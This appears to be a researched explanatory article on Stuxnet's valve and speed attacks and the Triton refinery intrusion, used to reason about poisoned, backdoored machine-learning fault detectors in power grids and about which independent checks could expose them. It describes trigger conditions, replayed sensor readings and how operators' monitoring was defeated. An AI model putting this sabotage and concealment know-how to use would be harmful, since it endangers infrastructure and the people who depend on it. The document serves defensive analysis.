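# Hidden, triggered sabotage in industrial controllers and what it teaches about backdoored fault detectors in power grids

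## Controllers, grid protection and learned fault detectors

Hidden, triggered sabotage of a control system is a change to its software that has no visible effect until a chosen condition arises. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by attacking programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that drive motors, valves and breakers in factories and utilities. Power grids may come to face a related problem. Engineers now train models on voltage and current measurements to recognise faults on power lines, and researchers have shown in simulation that tampering with the training can produce a model that works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. Such a model works quite differently from a factory controller, and whether instruments on the physical plant could expose it depends on how it works.

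### The controller's cycle

A PLC repeats one short routine for as long as it has power. It reads its inputs, such as temperatures, pressures and the positions of switches, and stores the values in memory. It runs its program on the stored values, then writes the results to its outputs, which open a valve or change the speed of a motor. One pass typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds.

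The program works on the copy in memory, and the operators' screens usually take their numbers from that memory too. Anyone who can rewrite the program may therefore be able to control both what the machinery does and what the staff can see of it.

Most PLCs belong to production systems, which act all the time. If they act badly, the product usually suffers measurably, sooner or later. A protection system does nothing in normal operation and acts only to prevent damage. On a power grid, the central part is the protective relay, which detects a fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. A relay on a quiet line can go a year or more without a fault to act on. Because doing nothing is correct nearly all of that time, a relay that will fail looks the same as one that will work until a fault occurs.

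A relay can fail to act when it should or act when it should not, and engineers call both misoperation. "Dependability" is the ability to avoid missed faults, and "security" is the ability to avoid needless trips, which is unrelated to cybersecurity. There is a trade-off between the two. More secure relays tend to be less sensitive or slower, and faster relays tend to operate falsely more often, according to PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a working group of specialists in power system relaying.

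### From short circuit to open breaker

When lightning hits a transmission line, the surge can jump across an insulator. The surge ends almost at once, but it leaves behind an arc, a channel of hot ionised air between one of the line's three conductors (its "phases") and the steel tower. The grid's current then runs through the arc to earth, so the current on that phase jumps and its voltage sags. The size of the jump varies widely. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) measured values from 283 to 27,395 amperes in the first full cycle across 8,618 simulated faults on a 90 kV line.

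At each end of the line, instrument transformers scale the voltage and current down to levels a relay can handle. The relay samples them many times per cycle, computes one or more quantities from the samples and compares them with its settings. If a quantity crosses its limit, the relay energises the breaker's trip coil. The breaker's contacts separate, and a new arc forms between them and goes out when the alternating current next passes through zero. On a transmission line the whole sequence commonly takes less than a tenth of a second. The breaker at the far end has to open too, because the grid feeds the fault from both sides.

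The arc on the tower goes out when no current sustains it, and the line can usually return to service. For a temporary fault on one phase, PSRC says the relays open that phase at both ends, wait typically less than a second and then reclose it, by which time the fault has gone in most cases.

What does the relay compute? Three principles do most of the work.

Overcurrent protection is the simplest kind. It trips when the current exceeds a set value, and often trips sooner when the excess is larger. It can miss a distant short circuit on a weakly supplied line, because such a fault can draw less current than ordinary heavy load.

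Distance protection divides voltage by current to get an impedance in ohms. Each kilometre of line has nearly the same impedance, so the result indicates how much line lies between the relay and the fault. A 100-kilometre line with an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre has 40 ohms in total. In normal operation, voltage is high and current moderate, so the relay might measure a few hundred ohms. If it measures 24,000 volts and 2,000 amperes during a fault, the impedance is 12 ohms, which puts the fault 30 kilometres away. Engineers usually set the instantaneous zone to about 80% of the line, here 32 ohms, so that a small measuring error does not trip the line for a fault beyond its far end. Any resistance in the fault itself, such as from dry soil or a tree, adds to the measured impedance and can make a fault inside the zone appear to be outside it.

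Differential protection compares the current entering the line with the current leaving it. On a healthy line the two match, apart from a small charging current. A larger difference means that current is escaping somewhere along the line. The test is very selective, but it needs measurements from both ends and a communication link between them.

### What a learned detector takes in and puts out

A conventional relay is already a kind of classifier. According to PSRC, nearly every relay extracts a feature from the waveform, such as a current or an impedance, and uses a threshold to classify the result as "fault" or "no fault". Engineers choose the feature and the threshold based on physics, system studies and experience, whereas a learned fault detector gets them by training on examples.

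Neural networks have been proposed as replacements for classical relays on transmission lines since at least 2004. The network in Vasilic (2004), *Fuzzy Neural Network Pattern Recognition Algorithm for Classification of the Events*, detected faults and identified their type and the section of the line where they occurred.

The detectors that Oelhaf and colleagues tested are a good example of current learned fault detectors. Each decision uses a 20-millisecond window of data, one cycle of a 50 Hz grid. The window holds 128 samples from each of 48 voltage and current channels, recorded at eight relay locations. One model takes the raw waveforms as input, while others take 304 quantities computed from them, such as average and peak values. Each model outputs *p*, the estimated probability of a fault, and the detector signals a trip when *p* reaches a threshold *τ*. The window moves forward every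 2.5 milliseconds, and the model computes a new *p*.

In a learned detector, the choice of *τ* sets the same trade-off between security and dependability. Oelhaf and colleagues picked the value that missed the fewest faults on validation data while raising a false alarm in at most one fault-free window in a thousand. At that setting, their best model, a gradient-boosted tree (many small decision trees added together), missed 0.007% of the windows in which a fault had fully developed. When they allowed only one false alarm in 100,000, it missed about 1.6%.

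Their comparison also shows that high summary scores can hide large differences in how many faults a detector misses. All three learned models scored above 0.999 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect. With the same false-alarm limit, however, the simplest model missed 1.99% of developed-fault windows, roughly 280 times the share that the best one missed. The study used simulated faults and idealised, synchronised measurements, and it included no independent disturbances, such as a transformer being switched on. Oelhaf and colleagues state that the results do not establish readiness for deployment.

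Other models locate faults as well as detect them. Bai, Wang and Li (2022) studied one in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*. Its inputs are quantities derived from voltage changes across a simulated grid with 68 buses, the nodes where lines meet. It outputs one of 87 labels, 86 for possible fault locations and one for "normal".

### Why engineers want one

The strongest practical reason to use learned fault detectors is that some faults draw very little current. A branch leaning on a wire, or a broken conductor lying on dry ground, can have a resistance of hundreds or thousands of ohms. Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues (2025), in *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders*, staged 22 such faults over three days on two working distribution circuits in California. In one test they laid a wire on wet soil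 with 1,600 ohms of resistance added in series. At 7,200 volts to ground, the current reached 2 amperes, so the fault itself had a resistance of about 2,000 ohms. A current that small is easy to miss in the normal load of a working feeder.

Faults involving branches were harder still to detect. Most freshly cut branches took 10 to 20 minutes to draw enough current to trip the test equipment's slowest setting, which was 4 amperes for a minute. Before that, less than an ampere flowed, often with no visible arc. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that faults should be caught at this early stage, because a fire is difficult to prevent once the charred wood starts to arc and burn. An engineer could set an overcurrent relay low enough to respond, but it might then trip in normal conditions. A model that detects subtle patterns in the waveform looks attractive, but it needs realistic training data.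 Fitzgerald and colleagues complain that developers have built many detection methods on clean laboratory faults, with no load on the circuit and no real path through the earth. They want much more field testing.

Another reason is the inverter, the electronic converter that connects solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Its control software caps the current to protect the semiconductors, so a nearby short circuit may raise the current only a little. The relation between voltage and current also depends partly on software instead of on the physics of a spinning generator. Protection settings chosen for conventional generators can therefore fail when inverters supply much of the power. Some solutions don't need learned models. Tsinghua University reports a successful field test of a differential scheme based on travelling waves, the fast electrical disturbances that spread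 along a line from a fault. The scheme, designed for lines with weak sources at both ends, operated for faults inside its zone and correctly identified those outside.

The PSRC working group is skeptical of replacing relays with learned models. It questions why a model would classify faults better than a relay if it uses the same features, or if it uses abstract features with no clear relation to the physics and thresholds set only from data. The group grants that learned methods can help where the physical model is imprecise or missing, which fairly describes the case of a branch leaning on a power line. It recommends adding learned methods to physics-based protection in such cases, but objects to replacing methods that have been tested by decades of use.

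### Which ones are in service, and what they may do

PSRC described two uses of AI in service in 2023. One is a relay function that helps decide when to reclose a breaker. After a relay opens the faulted phase, the two healthy phases can sustain a weak "secondary" arc, and reclosing onto it fails. A small neural network (PSRC illustrates one with nine neurons) checks the voltage on the open phase for signs of that arc. The relay weighs the network's output alongside the results of algorithms based on harmonics and voltage angles, so the network influences the reclosing of a breaker that ordinary protection has already opened. In the other use, a utility runs an optimisation program to choose settings for its distance relays, which then apply them in the ordinary way.

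More recent deployments tend to advise staff. In May 2026 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric opened a monitoring centre where machine-learning models continuously scan data from more than 5.5 million sensors (PG&E, 2026). A trained team reviews anomalies and decides whether to send a crew. In one case a crew found melted insulation on a transformer and replaced the unit. The utility says its monitoring intercepted 17 potential fires in 2025. It credits 13 of them to SmartDetect, which applies machine learning to smart-meter data, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026).

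An automatic power cut leaves no time for that kind of review. The same utility's sensitive wildfire settings clear a fault in nine cycles, or 0.15 seconds, and a 2026 pilot aims for four cycles. The utility's downed-conductor detection does cut power, and it caused 217 outages in 2025, but Filsinger Energy Partners do not indicate that it is machine-learned, so that evidence does not justify counting it as a learned detector.

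The clearest example of a learned model meant to open the circuit itself comes from the equipment maker Eaton. T&D World's *Harnessing AI for Wildfire Prevention* (2025), an article by one of Eaton's engineers, describes a model that detects faint faults from inside the control unit of a recloser, a breaker on a distribution line. Eaton designed it to de-energise the line without a communication link. The article reports "greater than 90% accuracy" in laboratory tests, which does not necessarily mean that the model detected more than 90% of faults. In April 2025 it was in pilots with several utilities and not yet on sale, and the article does not specify whether the pilot units were tripping lines or only gathering data. Pacific Gas and Electric and the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories are also developing ways to detect faint faults using digital relays or external computers,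 and DTECH's *AI-Driven Wildfire Detection and Prevention* (2026), a conference session, presented AI as well suited to the task.

Machine learning has gone further in household equipment, where ABB has launched circuit breakers that use it to tell dangerous arcs from harmless ones. In the published grid deployments, learned models have an advisory role or one vote among several, and none has sole authority to open a transmission line's breakers.

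### Logic bombs, backdoors and checks

A logic bomb is a set of hidden instructions that stay inactive until a specific condition, called the trigger, is met. In a PLC, the instructions are program code, which an engineer who obtains it can in principle read. A learned detector's behaviour instead depends on numerical values adjusted during training. There are often a great many of these values, and few of them mean anything on their own.

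Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or training process. It can leave a backdoor, a trained-in response that appears only when the trigger is present. Bai and colleagues stress that polluting a small portion of the training data can be enough to plant one. Researchers measure the result by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker wants both to be high, because a detector with low clean accuracy would do badly in its acceptance tests and not be installed.

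*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) distinguishes backdoors that suppress a real fault, raise a false alarm or name the wrong location. In relay terms, suppression undermines dependability and false alarms undermine security. Anyone who supplies training data has an opportunity to poison it, and there can be many suppliers. The makers of the secondary-arc network, for example, trained it mostly on simulations but added fault records from customers around the world. Nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with those records, but few buyers of such a relay could vouch for all of them.

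A plant-side check tests what the physical process is doing from outside the controller or model under suspicion. For example, a technician might measure a motor's speed with a handheld tachometer. Many such checks use a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a physical model predicts. Differential protection already works this way. The currents into and out of a healthy line should match, and any mismatch is the residual.

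The value of a check depends on its independence. A fully independent check shares no sensor, software, training data or supplier with what it checks, but real checks fall short of that. Two relays from different makers may take their readings from the same current transformer, and two learned detectors may have been trained on the same poisoned dataset, in which case their agreement proves very little.

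### False data and false judgement

A sabotaged controller can falsify readings, for instance by replaying old, normal ones to the staff while the machinery runs at a harmful speed. It can also leave the readings alone and falsify the commands. In both cases, the plant's behavior differs from what the control room shows or ordered, and a separate instrument on the machinery can detect the difference.

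A backdoored fault detector can cause harm even when every sensor reading is correct. During a short circuit, the relay's sensors might correctly register 8,000 amperes and a collapsed voltage while the model outputs "no fault". Comparing those sensors with a second set would not reveal the error, because the model makes it when it classifies the readings. Exposing the error takes a second judgment of the same event, perhaps from a distance relay that trips or from a person who reads the recording the next morning. A detector with a backdoor that suppresses faults also does nothing wrong until a fault and the trigger coincide, so an inspector has no error to measure before then. When a production controller runs a motor at the wrong speed, by contrast, the inspector has hours or weeks to measure it.

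The distinction is less clear in the published experiments than in principle. Bai and colleagues, and Jean and Kuniyilh, activate their backdoors by altering the measurements that reach the model. Some of the data are then false as well as the model's judgement, so comparing sensors might reveal the tampering. If the trigger were a genuine grid condition, there would be no altered measurements for the comparison to reveal.

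Whether an ordinary relay can check the learned detector also depends on the kind of fault. Any ordinary relay on the line can provide the second check for the 8,000-ampere short circuit. But an ordinary overcurrent relay won't trip when a branch draws only a quarter of an ampere, so the lack of a trip doesn't show whether the learned detector is poisoned.

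## The Stuxnet record

Researchers recovered and analyzed Stuxnet's code, so they know fairly well what its makers intended, but they know much less about what happened to the centrifuges. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed analysis of Stuxnet's two attacks, Langner (2013) concedes that no information exists on how many controllers Stuxnet infected at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant. He adds that, in theory, the plant's problems in 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

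Anyone with the skill can check claims about Stuxnet's code against the code itself, but claims about the plant rest on inspectors' counts of centrifuges, some photographs of the control room, and what officials told reporters. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) cites participants in the programme who said that the United States began the attacks under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated them.

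### A plant that expected breakage

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, turns about 63,000 times a minute, or a little over 1,000 times a second. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges formed a cascade of 15 connected stages, and 18 cascades formed a module.

The IR-1 is an old design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, put the failure rate at up to 10% a year, according to a Washington think tank's report, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran responded by building replacements faster than centrifuges broke, and by adding a protection system that kept the rest of a cascade running when some of its centrifuges failed.

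Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves. If a rotor began to shake, the valves isolated its centrifuge so that a burst of hot gas from a crash could not wreck the neighbouring ones. Technicians could then replace the machine while the others ran. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the rest, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess. An isolated centrifuge appeared as a grey dot on the control-room screen. Langner points out two such dots in an official press photograph from 2008, which suggests that officials were not embarrassed by them.

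### The valve attack

The earlier attack took over the controllers of this protection system. Someone uploaded a copy of the malware to a public scanning service in November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) reports signs that the project had begun by November 2005.

Stuxnet's trigger was a combination of process conditions indicating that the plant was running steadily. The valves had to have stopped changing state, most pressures had to be in their expected range, and either at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all the cascades for a combined total of more than 297 days. McDonald and colleagues estimate that the wait could last about 30 days. Langner thinks these conditions might have occurred together only very rarely.

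Once the conditions held, the code took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart. It then fed those 21 seconds back in a loop while it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each affected cascade. Gas kept flowing in at the feed stage but could not easily get out, so the pressure rose. This phase ended when a reading near the feed stage reached about five times its normal value, or after roughly two hours at most. For about seven minutes near the end, the code blocked any attempt to change the equipment's state. Then it reset itself and began waiting again.

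The plant's own program ran throughout, but it used the replayed readings and its commands had no effect. The screens and software alarms depended on the same readings, so they would have shown a healthy cascade.

Separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves. Langner believes, "with some uncertainty", that the attack corrupted the calibration of those controllers so that they read any pressure as normal. McDonald and colleagues, who worked at the security company Symantec, describe another group of valves that the code manipulated as controlling the flow into and out of each stage, whereas Langner's firm, The Langner Group, identifies the first fifteen of them as overpressure relief valves. If Langner is right on both points, the plant did have a second device monitoring the pressure, and the attackers could reach it through its data link to the infected controller.

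McDonald and colleagues note that at five times normal pressure the gas could turn solid, seriously harming the whole system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that one attack might destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or up to 54 if the outlets were also shut. Langner reads the attack's close monitoring of pressure as a sign of restraint, because solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of machines at once and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, preferably not during the attack itself. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

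### The speed attack

The version that made Stuxnet famous dates from 2009. It attacked the drive system instead of the protection system. The drive system sets rotor speed through frequency converters, which are power supplies that change a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current.

Stuxnet's trigger depended mostly on elapsed time. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the code counted about 13 days of normal running and then waited two more hours. It ran the motors at 1,410 turns a second for 15 minutes, then returned them to normal operation. About 27 days later, over 50 minutes, it slowed them to 2 turns a second and brought them back up to 1,064. The two sequences then alternated at intervals of about 27 days. Excess speed strains a rotor directly. Slowing it down and speeding it up again takes it through critical speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

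The rotors may never have reached the commanded speeds. Albright and colleagues calculated that the converters accelerated too slowly to reach 1,410 turns a second in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,007 turns a second, a speed Iran often used, would have reached about 1,324, which might still have been enough to break it. They think the speed may have fallen by less than 200 turns a second during the slow run before it ended. Langner, however, describes the same run as bringing the centrifuges nearly to a standstill.

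The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, which also refreshed the speed values in memory, so any screen that read them would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal running, so a frozen speed reading looks normal, though a frozen pressure reading might look odd. Many accounts say instead that the operators were watching a recording of normal speeds, and *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) still describes staff seeing sensor data recorded weeks earlier. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He says that only the valve attack used the 21-second recording, and that it would not have worked on the smaller controllers that ran the drives.

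Symantec's dossier contradicts Langner's account, stating that Stuxnet recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. The two may partly be describing different things, since Symantec places this playback in altered software on a Windows computer, whereas Langner is mainly discussing the controller. Langner wrote later and explains in detail how the values would have frozen, which is a reason to prefer his version, but the published analyses still conflict.

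The screen showed normal speeds in either case, but the difference matters more to someone designing a check. In the valve attack, the same 21 seconds of readings could have repeated more than 300 times, and software looking for exact repeats might have detected them. Researchers have since tested several ways to detect replay. If a value has merely stopped updating, checking when the controller last refreshed it would be more useful.

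### What the available checks would have shown

For the valve attack, nearly every automatic check at the plant depended on the infected controller.

| Check | What it would have shown during the valve attack | Did it rely on compromised data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control-room screens and software alarms | Normal pressures and valve positions | Yes, on the replayed readings |
| The protection system's own program | Normal running, and so no reason to act | Yes, and its commands had no effect |
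| Separate pressure controllers | Normal pressure, if Langner is right about the calibration | Probably |
| Vibration sensors | Shaking in a damaged centrifuge | The sensors may have been accurate, but their signals went to the system under attack |
| Uranium fed in, compared with product taken out | Too much feed for the amount of product | Apparently not |
| Examination of broken centrifuges | Early failure, or solidified gas if the pressure went too high | No |

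In the speed attack, more of the checks were out of the attackers' reach.

| Check | What it would have shown during the speed attack | Did it rely on compromised data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed display | The speed from before the attack | Yes |
| The frequency converters' own warnings | Nothing, because the attack sent commands to switch them off | Yes |
| Cascade protection system | Vibration and isolated centrifuges | No |
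| Staff listening in the cascade hall | A change in the sound of the machines | No |
| Reading the controller's program | A clean copy on an infected computer, the altered program on a clean one | Depends on the computer |
| Recording the controller's network traffic | Unexplained requests every five seconds | No, with separate recording equipment |
| Examination of broken centrifuges | Damage from two different kinds of stress, which would have confused the diagnosis | No |

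Langner gives the most weight to the sound. He argues that taking 164 centrifuges from full speed almost to a stop and back would have been noticeable. The malware may have made it more so by starting the attack on up to six cascades at once. Experienced staff would have had to take off their protective headsets to hear the change, he adds, and he does not report that anyone did hear it. The smaller speed changes that Albright and colleagues calculated weaken his argument a little. If the pitch follows the rotor, a rise from 1,007 to 1,324 turns a second is nearly five semitones. That is a large change in pitch, but spread over 15 minutes in a noisy hall, it would be easier to miss than a sudden jump.

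The network traffic would have been better evidence, although recording it checks the computers rather than the plant. An infected monitoring computer requested data from the controllers every five seconds, and this data had no place in the legitimate program. Langner writes that nobody could miss this in a properly equipped laboratory, and that an analyst at Natanz who looked closely would have known within hours that something was wrong. But the requests came from computers running a particular Siemens monitoring package, and it is unclear whether the plant used that package for its drives. Someone would also have had to examine the traffic, and a former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010.

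A handheld tachometer would have shown the true speed, but the attack ran for only 65 minutes in roughly every 54 days, so a single measurement at a random moment had about one chance in 1,200 of falling inside a run. Occasional independent checks are therefore of little use against a trigger this rare. A separate instrument that recorded speed continuously would have revealed the first run as soon as someone read the record.

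### Why the protection system did not give the attack away

The attackers left the cascade protection system working during the speed attack, although the valve attack had already given them the means to disable it. If a rotor cracked, the vibration sensor would have detected it, the valves would have isolated the centrifuge, and the exhaust valve would have relieved the pressure. If a whole stage was lost, the system would have dumped the cascade's gas. These responses would have kept one broken centrifuge from breaking the next.

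The protection system would not have shown the engineers why the rotor broke. A vibration sensor gives much the same signal whether a rotor has been driven too fast, is badly balanced or has a worn bearing. The system existed to make single failures unimportant, and the plant lost centrifuges all the time, so one more was no reason to open an investigation. Many failures at once would have been stranger. Langner compares the resulting search to "chasing a demon in the machine". To identify the cause, the protection system would have needed an independent record of rotor speed, which its own job did not require.

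Langner takes the attackers' decision to leave one safeguard running as more evidence that they wanted wear and confusion instead of a catastrophe. They did interfere with another safeguard. Symantec found that the speed attack suspended a routine in the drive controller that handles urgent events. If that routine handled the orderly shutdown of the machines, operators who noticed trouble could not have used it. But Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found nothing in the code to stop the plant from dumping its gas, so the plant may still have had at least one way to reach a safe state.

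The valve attack used the protective equipment to do the damage, which makes it the closer parallel to a poisoned fault detector. Triton, a later attack on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, is similarly close. However, the valve attack acted on a healthy cascade and produced an abnormal pressure that an uncorrupted gauge could have measured for up to two hours. A detector with a backdoor that suppresses faults changes nothing on a healthy line, so there is nothing abnormal to measure.

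### Found on office computers

No public record shows a plant-side check defeating Stuxnet. The discovery began with Windows computers that misbehaved.

The 2007 version spread only inside project files for Siemens controllers, and it looked much like one of them. Langner notes that the only odd thing about it was that it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. No antivirus company understood the sample at the time. The later versions were much more conspicuous. They copied themselves across office networks and USB sticks, and by 2010 they exploited four unpatched flaws in Microsoft's software and carried stolen digital certificates to make their files pass for a legitimate company's.

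In June 2010 a client asked VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus firm, why its machines kept rebooting (Kushner, *The Lessons of Stuxnet*). Kaspersky (2011), in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, credits Sergey Ulasen, who worked there, with discovering the malware. VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June, describing a new way of infecting Windows. A month later, Siemens said it was looking into reports of infections in its monitoring systems. Symantec did not explain publicly until 6 August, seven weeks after the first report, that the malware could plant hidden code on controllers. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

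The valve attack took even longer to uncover. The 2010 version contained disabled remnants of it, but researchers did not identify the complete 2007 sample until more than five years after someone had uploaded it. The Langner Group believes nobody would ever have found the valve attack without the cruder later version.

The way Stuxnet spread led to its discovery. Defenders can't count on similar luck with a learned fault detector, because the utility itself installs the poisoned model at the substation, so the model doesn't have to copy itself onto office computers to get there.

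Iran claims to have caught the attack itself. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that vigilant staff had discovered the virus exactly where it was meant to strike and had stopped it from doing harm, but he did not explain how. Six days later President Ahmadinejad said that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, which is hard to reconcile with Salehi's statement. Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran learned that the plant might be under attack.

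In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger describes the Iranians as baffled, firing people and taking centrifuges out of service as they tried to work out what was going wrong. His account draws on officials who had reason to be proud of the operation. In mid-November 2010, Iran stopped enriching for a time without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet had caused it. Iran may have stopped because equipment was damaged or in order to clean the controllers. The malware had been public for five months by then, so even a successful clean-up would not show that anyone had detected it by watching the plant.

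### How many centrifuges did it destroy?

The most often repeated figure, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues, who went through the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports cascade by cascade. One module, A26, stood out.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | With centrifuges disconnected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
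| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, which held 1,804 machines, though the disconnected centrifuges were not necessarily broken. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, equivalent to about six cascades and more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak.

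The code and the timing are both consistent with Stuxnet having broken the centrifuges. The code returns the motors to 1,064 turns a second, which is the IR-1's nominal speed according to an official who spoke to the think tank in 2008, before the analysts had seen the malware. Its top speed of 1,410 turns a second is close to the aluminium rotor's limit. Salehi's statement that a virus had reached Iran's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago" also fits the dates.

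Other facts fit less well. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of frequency converter that the code targets. The neighbouring module, A24, had no obvious widespread damage. Bad parts or bad assembly could have ruined A26, though that would not explain why its centrifuges took so long to fail. A26 went from 12 enriching cascades in June 2009 to 10 by mid-August, which may be too early for Stuxnet to have been the cause. The earliest infection that Symantec traced was on 23 June, at an outside organisation. The malware then had to get into the plant, probably on a USB stick, and count 13 days of normal running. It could have done so by mid-August only if it reached the plant quickly.

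The officials' version also has a dating problem. In the WGBH interview, a week after Obama let the operation continue, a new version of the code brings down 1,000 centrifuges. Sanger's reporting puts Obama's decision after the malware became public in the summer of 2010, but the inspection data put the large removal of centrifuges several months before that. There may have been two losses, the later one hidden by quick repairs, or someone may have misremembered.

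Estimates of the total have varied even within a single analyst's work. At the end of 2010, The Langner Group expected that the true number was already far above 984, the number of centrifuges in six cascades. In 2013, Langner called the outcome at the plant unclear but still estimated that the Iranian programme had been set back about two years. Sanger reported an internal official estimate of 18 months to two years, though some outside experts told him that the Iranians had recovered fairly quickly.

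The think tank grew more cautious. In February 2011 it still believed that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). In its update, which the Iran Times quotes, it found that the attack had not even delayed the build-up of enriched uranium, and that the "relatively limited damage" suggested centrifuges were harder to destroy this way than people thought.

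In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013), the main sceptic, judges the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She relies on the IAEA's physical inventory, which she considers the most credible information about the programme. It shows that the plant's performance improved every year, including during the period of the supposed damage. She accepts that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, but she sees no setback. The longer trend supports her view. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

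These positions conflict less than they seem to. Barzashka's case is strongest against the claim that Stuxnet held back the nuclear programme. It is weaker against the claim that many centrifuges broke, because Iran had enough spares to lose 1,000 machines and still raise its output. By Langner's count, it was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. The inspection reports are good evidence that Iran removed and replaced an unusual number of centrifuges that winter. It is reasonable to infer that Stuxnet broke them, and this is probably the best available explanation, but nobody has published evidence from the plant that would confirm or rule this out.

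There is even less evidence about the effect of the valve attack. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack worked, and the attackers later changed their method, which suggests that it did not do all they wanted. The Institute for Science and International Security looked for traces in the plant's uranium accounts. A cascade should take in about ten units of feed for each unit of product, and the plant used more than that for most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009. This excess is a residual in the ordinary sense, calculated from the material itself instead of from the pressure readings that the attack replayed. Up to 20% of the centrifuges also crashed in the plant's early phase, about the share that the institute's model of the attack predicts. But the institute concedes that incompetent operation could have caused the same failure rate, and that the plant's other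 problems could account for much of the wasted uranium.

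## Other recorded cases and what exposed them

Natanz lost so many centrifuges in normal operation that a few more were hard to notice. In 2017, by contrast, malware called Triton caused conspicuous failures at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Triton was written for one model of safety controller. It twice caused the safety equipment to shut down part of the plant when nothing in the plant was wrong, before anyone looked for an intruder.

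### Triton: the first shutdown

A safety controller is a PLC, built to a higher standard than most, that stops a process when it becomes dangerous. It does for a refinery roughly what a protective relay does for a power line. Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security firm, explains that each controller has three processor modules, which run the same logic and vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. The voting protects against random errors, such as a flipped bit in memory.

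Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from published accounts. The intruders got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. Around 29 May they used stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation. On 2 June their malware accidentally shut down a safety controller, which halted the refinery.

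Schneider Electric sent specialists. They tested the controller on site, took it to a laboratory and found nothing very unusual, according to a 2019 investigation by E&E News, an energy news service. The engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week.

The specialists may have found nothing because of how Triton was stored. Idaho National Laboratory notes that it existed only in the controller's working memory, so restarting the controller would remove it. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, adds that nobody can alter the controller's permanent copy of its built-in software. Unplugging the controller to take it to a laboratory would therefore have erased any implant before the specialists could examine it, though no published account confirms that this happened.

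### The second shutdown

The intruders spent another two months in the network testing their tools. Staff had left the safety controllers with a physical key turned to "program", which allows changes to the software. The controllers raised alarms about this on the operators' screens, but the operators dismissed them because their procedures only required them to acknowledge the alarms once a day.

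Five years later, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommended that other plants install an alarm for the "program" position. Petro Rabigh already had one, but staff learn very little from even an accurate alarm if they expect to see it every day.

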